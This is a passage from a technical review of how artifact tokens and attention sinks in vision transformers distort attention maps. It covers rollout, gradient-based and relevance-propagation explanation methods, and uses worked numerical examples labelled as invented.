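Fesser and colleagues then changed the sinks' value vectors in trained vision transformers and measured the effect on the final patch tokens. For no-op sinks, setting the vector to zero, replacing it with the head's average sink vector, and replacing it with a sink vector from another image had similar effects. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector changed the patch tokens much more, as did blocking attention to the sink. For broadcast sinks, setting the vector to zero changed the patch tokens substantially.

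Replacing a broadcast sink's value vector with one from a sink in another image changed the patch tokens much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector. In the tested heads, most of what the sinks passed on was therefore the same for every image, which supports the fixed-bias account. But the same sinks might affect the class token differently.

Fesser and colleagues also tested what happens when a model has another way to switch off its heads. They trained Large vision transformers with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method, and gave one model learned gates that could scale down the output of attention. They counted a sink whenever at least 90% of the tokens gave half or more of their attention to the same token. The gates reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. The total therefore rose, though it should have fallen if sinks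 existed only to absorb surplus attention.

This comparison is based on one training run per design. The disappearance of no-op sinks depends on how a sink is defined, because under a stricter definition the model without gates already had almost none. Broadcast sinks increased under both definitions.

### Filtered but necessary in OpenCLIP

The best evidence that artifact tokens can pass on very little comes from OpenCLIP. Darcet and colleagues ran the object-discovery method LOST separately on its queries, keys and values. In the model without registers, the query and key maps had artifact spots in the background, but the value map looked smooth. They suggest that the artifact tokens lie in the null space of the value matrix, which is the set of directions the matrix maps to zero.

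This observation comes from looking at example maps, and a smooth map does not prove that the value vectors are short, since they could be long but similar to those of ordinary patches. Short vectors are more likely, however, given the last-layer values that Baxevanakis and colleagues measured for the high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP Base and the long-key tokens in DINOv2 Large. For both models, a last-layer attention map probably overstates what these tokens contribute directly.

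Yet OpenCLIP does not work well without the outliers. Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons, the few neurons that create the outliers, to zero throughout the image. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (its accuracy without training on ImageNet's labels) had been 71.3%, and it fell by about 20%. They do not specify whether this is in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy, so the new accuracy could be about 51% or 57%. When they instead moved the outliers into an added register token, accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the model needed the outliers, but not in an image patch.

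Removing the outliers can greatly reduce accuracy even though their value vectors are short. Without a sink, the heads have to distribute its attention weight among the other tokens, whose contributions then become too large. The outliers may also contribute to other tokens in the middle layers, since they form at layer 6 of 12 and the value vectors were measured only in the last layer. Jiang and colleagues state that the outliers must be present either in a token or as a bias in the attention layers. They also cite Sun and colleagues (2024), who found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that very large activations in vision transformers act as constant biases.

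### What the tokens contain

Researchers find out what information a token holds by training linear probes, which are simple models that predict one property, such as a patch's position, from the token's vector. If a probe succeeds, the token contains that information in an accessible form.

Darcet and colleagues trained probes on the output tokens of DINOv2-g and found that high-norm tokens had lost much of their local information. One probe identified the exact position of a token's patch 41.7% of the time from ordinary tokens, but only 22.8% of the time from high-norm ones. Its guesses were off by an average of 0.79 patches for ordinary tokens and 5.09 for high-norm ones. Another probe reconstructed the patch's pixels with an error of 18.38 from ordinary tokens and 25.23 from high-norm ones.

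High-norm tokens also held far more information about the whole image than ordinary tokens did. Darcet and colleagues picked one token at random from each image and trained a classifier to predict the image's category from that token alone. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 79.1% with high-norm tokens, 17.1% with ordinary ones and 87.3% with the class token. A patch of empty sky does not show which aircraft is in the photograph, so a high-norm token there must have got this information from other patches.

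The aircraft result is among the most striking across the 14 datasets. The gap was even larger for identifying car models, where high-norm tokens reached 85.2% and ordinary ones 10.8%. On ImageNet, however, high-norm tokens reached 69.0% and ordinary ones 65.8%, and on a dataset of places they reached 55.1% and 53.1%. Ordinary tokens also contain information from the rest of the image, and on some tasks they are almost as useful.

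Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the probes on more models, using ImageNet for the classification test. They defined high-norm tokens as the 2% with the highest norms in each model.

| Model | Position accuracy, ordinary tokens | Position accuracy, high-norm tokens | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary tokens | ImageNet accuracy, high-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
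| OpenCLIP Base | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT-III Medium | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2 Small | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% | 13.4% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVTv2-b2 | 37.8% | 100% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The replication supports both original findings for DINOv2 giant, and its gap on ImageNet is wider than the one Darcet and colleagues found. The classification result also holds for OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. DINOv2 Small serves as a control because it has no clear outliers, and its two groups of tokens differ by only 1.4 percentage points on ImageNet. Jiang and colleagues found a similar advantage in DINOv2 Large, where a high-norm token gave 84.5% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a patch near the centre of the image and 85.6% for the class token.

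The position result is less general. In OpenCLIP Base, the probe predicted the exact position slightly more often from high-norm tokens, but its average error was larger (6.38 patches, against 3.87 for other tokens). Always guessing the centre of the image would have given an average error of 5.35. DeiT-III Medium showed the reverse, with slightly lower accuracy but a smaller average error for high-norm tokens. The tokens with the highest norms gave worse position accuracy even in DINOv2 Small, which has no artifacts, so part of that difference can arise without them.

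In PVTv2-b2, both results are the opposite of those in DINOv2 giant. The claim that high-norm tokens store image-wide information therefore applies to the standard vision transformers in these tests, but not to every architecture.

Probes show what a token contains, but attention passes on only what the value matrix extracts from it. A token could hold the name of the aircraft in directions that the value matrix ignores. The class token might also already have the same information. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested for this overlap by adding registers to a classifier that already used the class token and the average of the patch tokens. Accuracy changed from 82.28% to 82.12% for DINOv2 Small and from 86.62% to 86.74% for DINOv2 Large.

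Registers seem to take over the content of artifact tokens as well as their high norms. In a separate experiment on the aircraft dataset, Darcet and colleagues obtained 73.3% from the high-norm patches of a model without registers. With one register, the high-norm patches disappeared and the register gave 71.1%.

### Does the content depend on the image?

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), who developed the *SINDER* method for repairing DINOv2, found instead that high-norm tokens were almost identical across images, and that they could predict the tokens' direction from a property of the network's weights. If the vectors were exactly the same in every image, they would carry no information about any particular image, and Darcet and colleagues' classifier could not have recognised aircraft from them.

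In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) offer an explanation for the conflict. They studied the giant version of DINOv2 with registers, in which one register had by far the highest norm for every image. Just before the last layer, that register's vectors for different images had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989, but a few dimensions had enormous values that dominated the comparison.

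A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose two vectors both have an entry of 100 in one dimension. Their other entries form two vectors of length 3.3 that are completely unrelated, with a cosine similarity of zero. The similarity of the full vectors is then

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 3.3^2} \approx 0.9989$$

The number alone therefore cannot show that the tokens are the same for every image.

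Lappe and Giese also found that the network's normalisation step scales down the enormous dimensions before attention uses the vector. The query, key and value matrices can then reduce them further or give them no weight. A single token could therefore have a nearly constant key, which attracts attention in every image, and a value vector that depends on the image. This would explain how the same token can look like a fixed sink in one measurement and a source of image-wide information in another.

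Their measurements concern a register, and although the high similarity leaves room for differences, it doesn't show that those differences matter. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) provide more direct evidence that registers vary with the image. They trained a separate network to reconstruct photographs from the output of a vision transformer. Given four registers and no patches, the network recovered some of the colours and textures but lost most of the objects and their layout.

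In another test, Drexlin and colleagues kept a photograph's patch tokens but replaced its registers with those from a recoloured version. The reconstruction's average colour moved towards that of the recoloured version. The registers clearly contained information about the particular photograph, but the experiment tests how a separate decoder can use them, and the original model may use them differently.

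A high-norm token can contain plenty of information about an image while some heads pass on a nearly constant vector from it, which partly explains the apparent conflict with the value-swapping experiment by Fesser and colleagues. Swapping in another image's value vector also had a smaller effect, but still some effect, so the results would fit a value vector with a large constant part and a smaller part that depends on the image.

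The class token may get more of the image-specific part than the patches do. In the giant DINOv2 with registers, Lappe and Giese found that the class token's output followed the contribution of the registers more closely than that of the patches. Their comparison removes anything that is the same for every image, so a constant vector could not produce this match.

### Do sinks oppose other tokens?

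Cunningham and Cirone propose that sinks have a more active function. In the language models they studied, the first token's value vector pointed away from the other tokens' value vectors. When a head has no clear target and spreads small weights over many tokens, their contributions can add up to an unwanted change. They argue that the sink suppresses this change by adding a vector in the opposite direction.

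Suppose the artifact's value vector in the two-token example is (0, −0.25) instead of (0.1, 0). Its contribution is then (0, −0.2), which cancels half of the object patch's (0, 0.4). The contribution weights are −1 for the artifact and 2 for the object patch. Norm-weighted attention gives 0.2 and 0.4, which shows that the artifact matters but not that it cancels part of the object patch's contribution.

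If artifact tokens in vision transformers did the same, a bright spot could mark a token that reduces the influence of the object. The evidence so far does not establish this. In the kind of language model Cunningham and Cirone tested, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token receives no information from the rest of the text. An artifact patch can receive information from the entire image, and its value vector need not have a similar function.

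Fesser and colleagues zeroed the value vectors of no-op sinks in vision transformers with little effect, so those sinks cannot be opposing the other vectors much. Broadcast sinks could be, since removing their contribution changed the patch tokens substantially. But value length and stable rank do not measure whether a sink's vector points with or against the others. Computing contribution weights for the class token of a vision transformer would test this directly.

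### The pixels under the spot

All of these accounts concern what the token does for the rest of the network, but people who look at an attention map usually want to know whether the model used what is visible at the bright spot. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens onto misleading words, which worked as well as painting over the words.

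The intervention changed about 0.02% of CLIP's neurons, whereas painting over the text covered roughly 10% of the image. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the information in those patches was lost from the computation rather than moving to other tokens. If it had moved, the words should have kept misleading the model.

Natural artifacts usually form in patches that resemble their neighbours, where overwriting local information loses less. Their tokens can retain traces of that information, as the position probes show. But when an artifact forms on a patch of sky, its brightness in the attention map is poor evidence that the model used the sky. The token may be reducing a head's output, supplying a fixed bias or passing on information about an aircraft elsewhere in the photograph. In any of these cases, removing the token can harm the model even if the pixels under it had no influence on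 the answer.

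## How attention rollout carries the distortion across layers

An artifact token on a patch of sky may hold information about an aircraft elsewhere in the photograph. Attention rollout is meant to trace such information back through the layers to the patches it came from, so it could in principle highlight the aircraft instead of the sky. Whether it does depends on which tokens the artifact token attends to, the layer at which the artifact forms, and how much of the token's content comes from the MLPs, which rollout ignores.

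### The algorithm

Abnar and Zuidema proposed rollout for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). In the upper layers, each token's representation mixes information from many input tokens, so attention to a token there does not show which inputs matter. Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much of each input reaches a token in the top layer.

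In a vision transformer with 196 patches and a class token, each head has a 197 by 197 attention matrix in each layer. Row i holds the weights that token i gives to all the tokens. Rollout averages the matrices of a layer's heads into one matrix Ā, then mixes it in equal parts with the identity matrix I:

$$\hat{A}_\ell = 0.5\,\bar{A}_\ell + 0.5\,I$$

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries each token's existing vector forward. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all L layers, with the last layer on the left:

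$$R = \hat{A}_L \, \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

The class token's row of R, without its entry for itself, gives the map.

The multiplication adds up the contributions of every path from the class token to a patch. Suppose the class token gives 40% of its last-layer attention to token 5, and token 5 gives 60% of its attention to patch 9 one layer earlier. Halving reduces these weights to 0.2 and 0.3, so this path adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to patch 9's score. Patch 9 can therefore appear bright even if the class token never attends to it directly.

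Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a blank and recorded how much the predicted probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the class token's weights was 0.71 for rollout over all six layers, 0.69 for raw attention in the first layer, and 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer. On a larger model trained to classify sentiment, they compared the weights with input gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.13 for rollout and at most 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer.

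*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) notes that these tests compared rollout only with raw attention and measured importance only through the network under study. The tests also provide little evidence about artifacts, because raw attention was almost uniform above the third layer in the examples that Abnar and Zuidema plotted, whereas a few tokens can receive most of the attention in a vision transformer with artifacts.

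### What rollout leaves out

Rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight for every token in every layer, although their relative influence in the network depends on the lengths of the two vectors being added. It also ignores value vectors, so it treats an attention weight as a contribution even when the attended token passes on almost nothing. It leaves out the MLPs on the assumption that a token leaving a layer is a mixture of the tokens that entered it, with at least half coming from its own position.

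Each row of R sums to one, so rollout always divides the full credit among the input tokens and cannot assign any to a fixed vector from the network's parameters. All its weights are positive, so it cannot represent one token cancelling part of another. Lu and colleagues found signs of such cancellation in CLIP Large. In layers 9 and 10, the tokens that were turning into sinks tended to push against one another's vectors, and each token's value vector pointed against the token itself. Rollout would count that self-attention as preserving the token.

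*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) describes rollout as a summary of how attention spreads and states that it is not a faithful attribution of the model's output. The paper studies transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar measurements, with one token per variable.

They also explain why the rows of a rollout matrix become similar. They measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most dissimilar rows. It is 1 if two rows have no overlap and 0 if all rows are identical. When it is small, every token has nearly the same rollout map. In their trained models, the coefficient fell with depth. If the same happens in a vision transformer, the class token's rollout map mostly shows which patches the network as a whole uses, and little that is specific to the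 class token.

### A two-state model

A simplified model with invented numbers illustrates when rollout makes an artifact brighter. Suppose every layer has the same attention pattern, with one artifact token and many ordinary tokens, including the class token. Each ordinary token gives a share s of its attention to the artifact, and the artifact gives a share t of its own attention to itself. The rest goes to ordinary tokens.

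After mixing with the identity matrix, an ordinary token has a weight of s/2 on the artifact, and the artifact has a weight of (1 + t)/2 on itself. Let x be the rollout weight that the class token places on the artifact, and y the weight that the artifact places on itself. With no layers, x is 0 and y is 1. Each added layer changes them to

$$x' = \left(1-\tfrac{s}{2}\right)x + \tfrac{s}{2}\,y, \qquad y' = \tfrac{1-t}{2}\,x + \tfrac{1+t}{2}\,y$$

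Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap y − x shrinks by the same factor in every layer, r = (1 + t − s)/2. Since x grows by s/2 times the gap at each step, adding up the steps gives the artifact's share after L layers:

$$x_L = \frac{s}{1-t+s}\left(1-r^L\right)$$

As layers are added, the artifact's share tends to s/(1 − t + s). The table uses s = 0.3, so the artifact receives 30% of the class token's attention in an ordinary last-layer map.

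| Artifact's attention to itself (t) | Rollout share after 6 layers | After 12 layers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 43% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 55% | 70% | 75% |
| 1 | 62% | 86% | 100% |

The limit exceeds s only if t is greater than s, that is, if the artifact attends to itself more than the other tokens attend to it. Rollout amplifies the spot strongly only when the artifact attends mainly to itself, because credit that reaches it can then leave only through the small share of attention it gives to other tokens. If the artifact attends to the other tokens instead of itself, rollout passes the credit on and the spot becomes dimmer than on the last-layer map. With several artifacts, s and t are shares for the whole group, so attention from one artifact to another counts towards t.

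*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this reasoning. An attention matrix can be read as a table of transition probabilities, so multiplying the layers' matrices amounts to taking one random step per layer. The paper shows that adding the identity matrix to a single attention matrix slows the approach to its long-run distribution but does not change that distribution. In a deep enough model with the same attention in every layer, the half weight on the residual connection therefore does not protect a rollout map from an artifact.

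The gap between the two rows, r^L, is also the Dobrushin coefficient of this model. After 12 layers the gap is 0.07 for t = 0.9 and 0.0002 for t = 0.3, so at t = 0.3 the artifact and the class token have practically the same rollout map.

### Artifacts that form midway

Artifacts do not exist in the early layers. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, they form at layer 6 of 12. Rollout traces credit from the last layer to the first, so it traces the credit that gathers on an artifact in the upper layers back through the lower ones. There the token is an ordinary patch token that attends to other patches, and rollout redistributes its credit to them.

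If the two-state pattern with t = 0.9 holds only in the upper six layers of a 12-layer model, 55% of the class token's credit is on the artifact halfway down, according to the table. In each of the lower six layers, the residual connection keeps half of a token's credit on that token, so only 1/64 (1.6%) of the artifact's credit stays on its own patch through all six. If these layers spread their attention evenly over all 197 tokens, the artifact's patch ends up with 1.4% of the map and every other patch with about 0.5%.

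Almost all the credit is now spread thinly across the image, but the artifact's patch would still be the brightest. The usual scaling sets the lowest value to black, which removes an even background and leaves the bright spot. The background becomes visible only if the lower layers favour some patches over others. A patch that attracted three times the average attention in those layers would receive about 1.5% of the credit, slightly more than the artifact's patch. If the early heads attend mainly to neighbouring patches, the spot would blur around its original position.

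In deeper models, rollout should more often spread an artifact's credit into a haze than leave it on the artifact's own patch. The outliers in DINOv2-g separate from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40. After 15 halvings, the residual connection alone leaves 0.003% of an artifact's credit on its own patch, compared with 0.4% for an average patch in a grid of 256. Even if the patch gave a fifth of its attention to itself in each early layer, only 0.05% would remain. The same dilution affects the tokens on the object, so a hazy rollout map is not by itself evidence of artifacts.

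The drawn map may also leave out some of the credit. Fesser and colleagues found that the class token is the main sink in the early layers of three large models. In such models, rollout would move credit onto the class token, which the map omits.

The weight that ends up on the artifact depends on the order of multiplication. *ASAP* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a product of the same kind of matrices to decide which patches a model can merge or drop, and describes the sink as a token that steadily accumulates weight. However, it places the first layer on the left, so its random walk ends in the upper layers, where the sink exists. In the invented 12-layer model above, that order leaves 55% of the weight on the artifact, compared with 1.4% in Abnar and Zuidema's order.

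Lee and colleagues' accumulation result therefore does not apply to a standard rollout map. Their accumulated matrix does separate background from object well enough to be useful. Using it to merge background patches lowered the ImageNet accuracy of DeiT-Base, a vision transformer trained with labels, by 0.12 percentage points. Using one layer's attention instead lowered it by 2.37 points.

### When an MLP overwrites the token

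A haze is probably not a reasonable result, because much of the artifact's content seems to come from the MLPs rather than from the patches that share its credit. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, for example, a few neurons in the layer 6 MLP cause the jump in norm by adding fixed vectors to the token. If a token's length is 1 before the MLP and 10 afterwards, the old content makes up about a tenth of the new vector's length, and the rest comes from directions stored in the network's weights.

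Rollout does not account for the MLP's change to the token's vector. When it traces credit down through layer 6, it treats the new vector as the old one and passes all the credit to the patches that the old one drew on. If the upper layers mainly use what the MLP added, those patches receive credit for a nearly constant component.

The error may be only partial, because the neurons respond to the token's contents, so the image affects where and how strongly they activate. Probes have also recovered a good deal of image-wide information from artifact tokens in DINOv2. But rollout cannot separate the influence of such information from that of the MLP's fixed vectors.

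### Changing the weights

The two-state model also gives an idea of how changes to the algorithm would affect artifacts, again with invented numbers.

Discarding low attention weights before multiplying makes a map look sharper, but it would favour the artifacts, whose weights are the highest. In the invented example given earlier, a head gave 69.5% of its attention to four artifact tokens and 12.7% to 40 object patches. If rollout kept only the 20 highest of these weights and rescaled them, the artifacts' share would rise to 93%.

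Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector would help with some artifacts. With s = 0.3 and t = 0.9, suppose the artifact's value vector is a fifth as long as the others. After each row is rescaled to sum to 1, s falls to 0.08 and t to 0.64, and the artifact's limiting share drops from 75% to 18%. The method would change nothing for a broadcast sink, whose value vector has an ordinary length. Rescaling each row also hides how small a head's output is when most of its attention goes to a near-zero vector. A consistent version would have to give that head less weight relative to the residual connection.

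A more realistic residual weight could even make the spot brighter. An artifact's vector is so long that one attention update may barely change it. For an artifact with s = t = 0.3, raising its residual weight from 50% to 95% while keeping the other tokens at 50% would raise its limiting share from 30% to 81%. Correcting one assumption but not the others can thus make the map less faithful to what the network does.

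Abnar and Zuidema suggested building on "effective" attention weights, which leave out the part of the attention pattern that cannot affect a head's output, or adjusting the weights with gradients, as later methods do. They also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow from the top token to each input. In their tests, attention flow gave correlations similar to rollout's or somewhat higher. But by their estimate, its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square. This is a serious obstacle for images with hundreds of patches.

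### What nobody seems to have measured

No published study appears to compare rollout maps from the same vision transformer with and without registers. Darcet and colleagues show last-layer attention maps for their three pairs of models, and the maps are much cleaner with registers. Baxevanakis and colleagues show the same kind of improvement for DINOv2-g. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) also compares attention maps and describes severe artifacts in DeiT-III and CLIP. In DINOv2 it reports only a single suspicious patch, which registers suppress. These comparisons do not show how registers affect the product of attention across all layers.

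A cleaner last-layer map does not guarantee a cleaner rollout map. Registers replace the artifact tokens as attention sinks, and because they don't correspond to any image location, credit that stays on them isn't shown on the map. But registers also gather information from patches, and rollout would trace part of their credit back to those patches. The rollout map could therefore still show diffuse credit across the image after the artifact's bright spot is gone.

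Published figures for s and t also seem to be missing. The closest evidence is an example from CLIP Large in which Lu and colleagues plotted the attention between groups of tokens. In layers 9 and 10, the emerging sinks attended strongly to themselves and to the class token. In layers 11 to 13, they drew a large share of attention from all tokens. This suggests that t is high while the sinks form and s is high afterwards. If t stays high, that would favour amplification in the upper layers. Anyone with the attention matrices could compute both shares layer by layer.

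### An audit that favours rollout

The strongest recent case for rollout is *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026), which argues that an explanation is more faithful when it is based on the operations the model uses to reach its decision. Attention matrices direct information to the class token, and rollout takes them from the same forward pass that produced the prediction. The paper acknowledges that rollout averages heads and multiplies layers, which the model itself never does, but still calls the result a first-order property of the decision. That claim is too strong, because rollout ignores value vectors and MLPs.

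Their main dataset contains about 173,000 maps of the faulty chips on semiconductor wafers, each labelled with one of nine classes. They trained four kinds of network with three random seeds each. They used rollout to explain one of these, a small vision transformer with 12 layers and 256 patches. For the other three (two convolutional networks and a Swin transformer), they used Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by gradients.

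Jia and colleagues measured faithfulness by setting pixels to zero, starting with those the map ranked highest, and tracking the probability of the predicted class. The deletion score is the area under the resulting probability curve. A low score means the probability fell quickly, so the highest-ranked pixels mattered to the prediction. Over 594 test images per network, rollout on the vision transformer scored 0.211, while Grad-CAM on the other networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525.

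That comparison mixes the effect of the explanation method with that of the network, so the tests on the vision transformer alone are more informative. Grad-CAM scored 0.492 there, about the same as deleting pixels in random order (0.480). The class token's last-layer attention scored 0.367, so combining the layers improved on the ordinary attention map. RISE did better still. This black-box method covers random parts of the image 4,000 times and records how the prediction changes.

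| Method, applied to the vision transformer | Deletion score, wafer maps | Deletion score, product photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| Last-layer class-token attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |

The second column comes from MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of products with and without defects, where Jia and colleagues used pretrained networks and a single seed. Rollout again had a better deletion score than last-layer attention, but a worse one than Grad-CAM had on the other three networks (0.413 to 0.671). Yet rollout's maps overlapped best with the annotated defects, at 0.244. RISE came next, with 0.206 on one of the convolutional networks, and Grad-CAM reached at most 0.141.

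The wafer result also depends on how the pixels are removed. Setting them to zero is a natural choice because zero is the value of the empty background in a wafer map. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, rollout's score worsened from 0.221 to 0.693 on the seed they tested, and Grad-CAM on one of the convolutional networks did best with 0.559. They suggest that blurring a compact cluster of faults leaves enough of it visible for the network to recognise. They conclude that a faithfulness score applies to a particular combination of model, explanation method and way of removing pixels, and they do not claim a general ranking.

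The vision transformer was also the least accurate of the four networks on the wafer maps, with a balanced accuracy of 80% compared with 90% for the convolutional networks. Its lower accuracy does not seem to explain its low deletion score, which was 0.216 on the 140 images that all four networks classified correctly.

The audit reports neither token norms nor results for a version of the model with registers, so its good wafer result may come from a network without artifacts. Jia and colleagues noticed bright spots that recurred near the edge of the wafer in most classes, and suggested that the model was responding to the boundary between wafer and background. High-norm tokens also tend to appear near the border of an image, so a norm map of the same network would help check that explanation.

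## What gradients and relevance propagation filter out, and what they miss

Rollout produces the same map for an image whatever class it is meant to explain, so a photograph of a cat beside a dog gets one map for both animals. Gradient methods start from the score for one class and calculate how much it would change if the attention changed slightly. An artifact token fades from the map if attention to it hardly affects the score, but it stays bright if it holds information that the score depends on, even when that information came from another part of the image.

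### Weighting attention by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply every attention weight by its gradient. Let A be a head's attention matrix in one layer, and y the class score, the model's output for a class before conversion to a probability. The gradient ∇A has one entry per attention weight, which is the change in y per unit increase in that weight. The method multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

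$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\right]$$

A relevance matrix R starts as the identity matrix and accumulates the result layer by layer, from the lowest layer up:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

The class token's row of R gives the map. Later papers call the method CheferCAM.

A short derivation shows what the gradient measures. Let g be the gradient of the class score with respect to a head's output, the weighted sum of the value vectors. Then

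$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} = g \cdot v_i$$

The gradient is near zero if the value vector is short or points in a direction that doesn't affect the class score. Multiplying the gradient by aᵢ gives the token's contribution to that score, to a first approximation.

In the invented example below, the class token attends to an artifact token, an object patch and a background patch. The two artifact rows show alternative cases for the same token.

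| Token | Attention weight | Gradient | Weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact, idle | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Artifact, informative | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Object patch | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Background patch | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The idle artifact drops from the brightest of the three tokens to the darkest. The informative artifact stays brightest, at 2.6 times the object patch. Its brightness is correct for the token, which does raise the class score. But if the token sits on a patch of sky and holds information about an aircraft, a viewer would wrongly conclude that the model recognised the aircraft from the sky.

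An artifact fades only if its gradient is very small, because the gradient is multiplied by the artifact's large attention weight. In the earlier example with 196 patches, each artifact had about 55 times the attention weight of an object patch, so it would be dimmer than the object patch only if its gradient were less than 1/55 as large. A short value vector may not reduce the gradient enough. If the artifact's value vector were a fifth as long as the object patch's and pointed in an equally favourable direction, the artifact would still be about 11 times as bright.

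### Accumulating over layers

The accumulation step can pass some of an artifact's credit to the patches that supplied its information. In the lower layers, the artifact's row of Ā has large entries where the artifact attended to a patch and this raised the class score. But adding Ā R to R leaves existing credit in place, whereas rollout halves a token's own share at every layer.

Suppose each token's row of Ā adds up to ρ in every lower layer, and no credit returns to the artifact. After k layers, the artifact's patch keeps 1/(1 + ρ)ᵏ of the credit that reached it. With six layers and ρ = 1, this is 1.6%, the same as for rollout. With ρ = 0.5 it is 9%, and with ρ = 0.1 it is 56%. Chefer and colleagues note that gradient weighting typically makes the accumulated values small. In models where text and image attend to each other, they correct for this by rescaling each row to sum to one. Their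 rule for ordinary self-attention has no such step, so more of an informative artifact's credit should stay on its own patch than under rollout.

### Grad-CAM on patch tokens

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, whose feature maps have several channels, each with one number per image position. It weights each channel by its average gradient over all positions, then adds up the weighted channels. A vision transformer offers several possible substitutes for these channels. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) sets out a framework for the choices involved, including which features to use and how to aggregate them. An artifact can therefore affect two maps labelled "Grad-CAM" differently.

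*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, an earlier paper by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, treats the attention heads of the last layer as channels, so all patches in a head share one weight. In the idle case above, the average gradient is (0.01 + 2 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.70. Multiplying it by the attention weights gives 0.49 for the artifact, 0.14 for the object and 0.07 for the background. The artifact remains the brightest because the average replaces its own near-zero gradient.

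Another version uses the entries of the patch tokens as channels. If w is the gradient averaged over all tokens and zᵢ is a patch token, the brightness, up to a constant, is

$$b_i = (w \cdot z_i)^+$$

The token's norm therefore directly affects its brightness. Suppose w has length 1, an object token has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with w, and an artifact token has length 100 and a similarity of 0.1. Their brightness values are 3 and 10, so the artifact token looks brighter although it matches the class direction less well. If its similarity were negative, it would appear as a very dark spot in the map.

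A third version multiplies each token by its own gradient, which avoids the averaging. Every version depends on the choice of layer. At the network's output, only the class token goes to the classifier, so all patch tokens have a gradient of zero and Grad-CAM produces a blank map.

### LeGrad and the missing attention weight

*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient without the attention weight. At each layer, it averages all the tokens and applies the classifier to that average, or compares it with a text prompt for CLIP, to get a provisional class score. It then takes the gradient of this score with respect to that layer's attention weights, keeps the positive part, and averages over the heads and the attending tokens. The final map is the average over layers.

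High attention alone does not make a token bright. In the example, the idle artifact has a brightness of 0.01, while the object patch has a brightness of 2. The informative artifact is still visible at 1.5, but it is no longer brighter than the object patch.

LeGrad's drawback is that its map hardly reflects how much attention a patch received, because the attention weight affects the map only indirectly, through the MLP that follows attention. A patch with a weight of 0.001 and a gradient of 3 would be the brightest on the map, although it contributes only 0.003 to the score.

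Bousselham and colleagues compared example maps from several methods. Raw attention highlighted a few isolated spots, often in the background, and gradient-weighted attention had similar artifacts. In one photograph, the basket named in the prompt barely stood out. LeGrad's maps were cleaner. The researchers attribute this to very small gradients in regions whose activations are the same for every prompt.

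Gradients do not always filter out an artifact that contributes equally to every class. If an artifact token adds 1 to the scores for both "cat" and "dog", each score can have a large gradient at that token, even though the token does not help the model choose between them. The artifact could therefore appear in the map of every class. Taking the gradient of the difference between two scores would remove this shared contribution.

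LeGrad's measured advantage also depends on how the maps are turned into masks. Bousselham and colleagues kept everything above half of the maximum brightness, so one surviving artifact can push the whole object below that threshold. On OpenImages, a large and varied photograph collection, the overlap scores for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, out of 100, were 0.9 with raw attention, 5.9 with gradient-weighted attention and 48.4 with LeGrad. On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, a measure that needs no threshold gave much closer scores of 76.1, 78.3 and 82.5. Some of the large gap on OpenImages may therefore come from the threshold rather than from a better ranking of the patches.

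### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the neurons of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes its conservation principle, that the contributions in every layer add up to the class score. If an artifact token contributes 2 to a score of 3 and an object patch contributes 1, LRP assigns 2 to the token and 1 to the patch.

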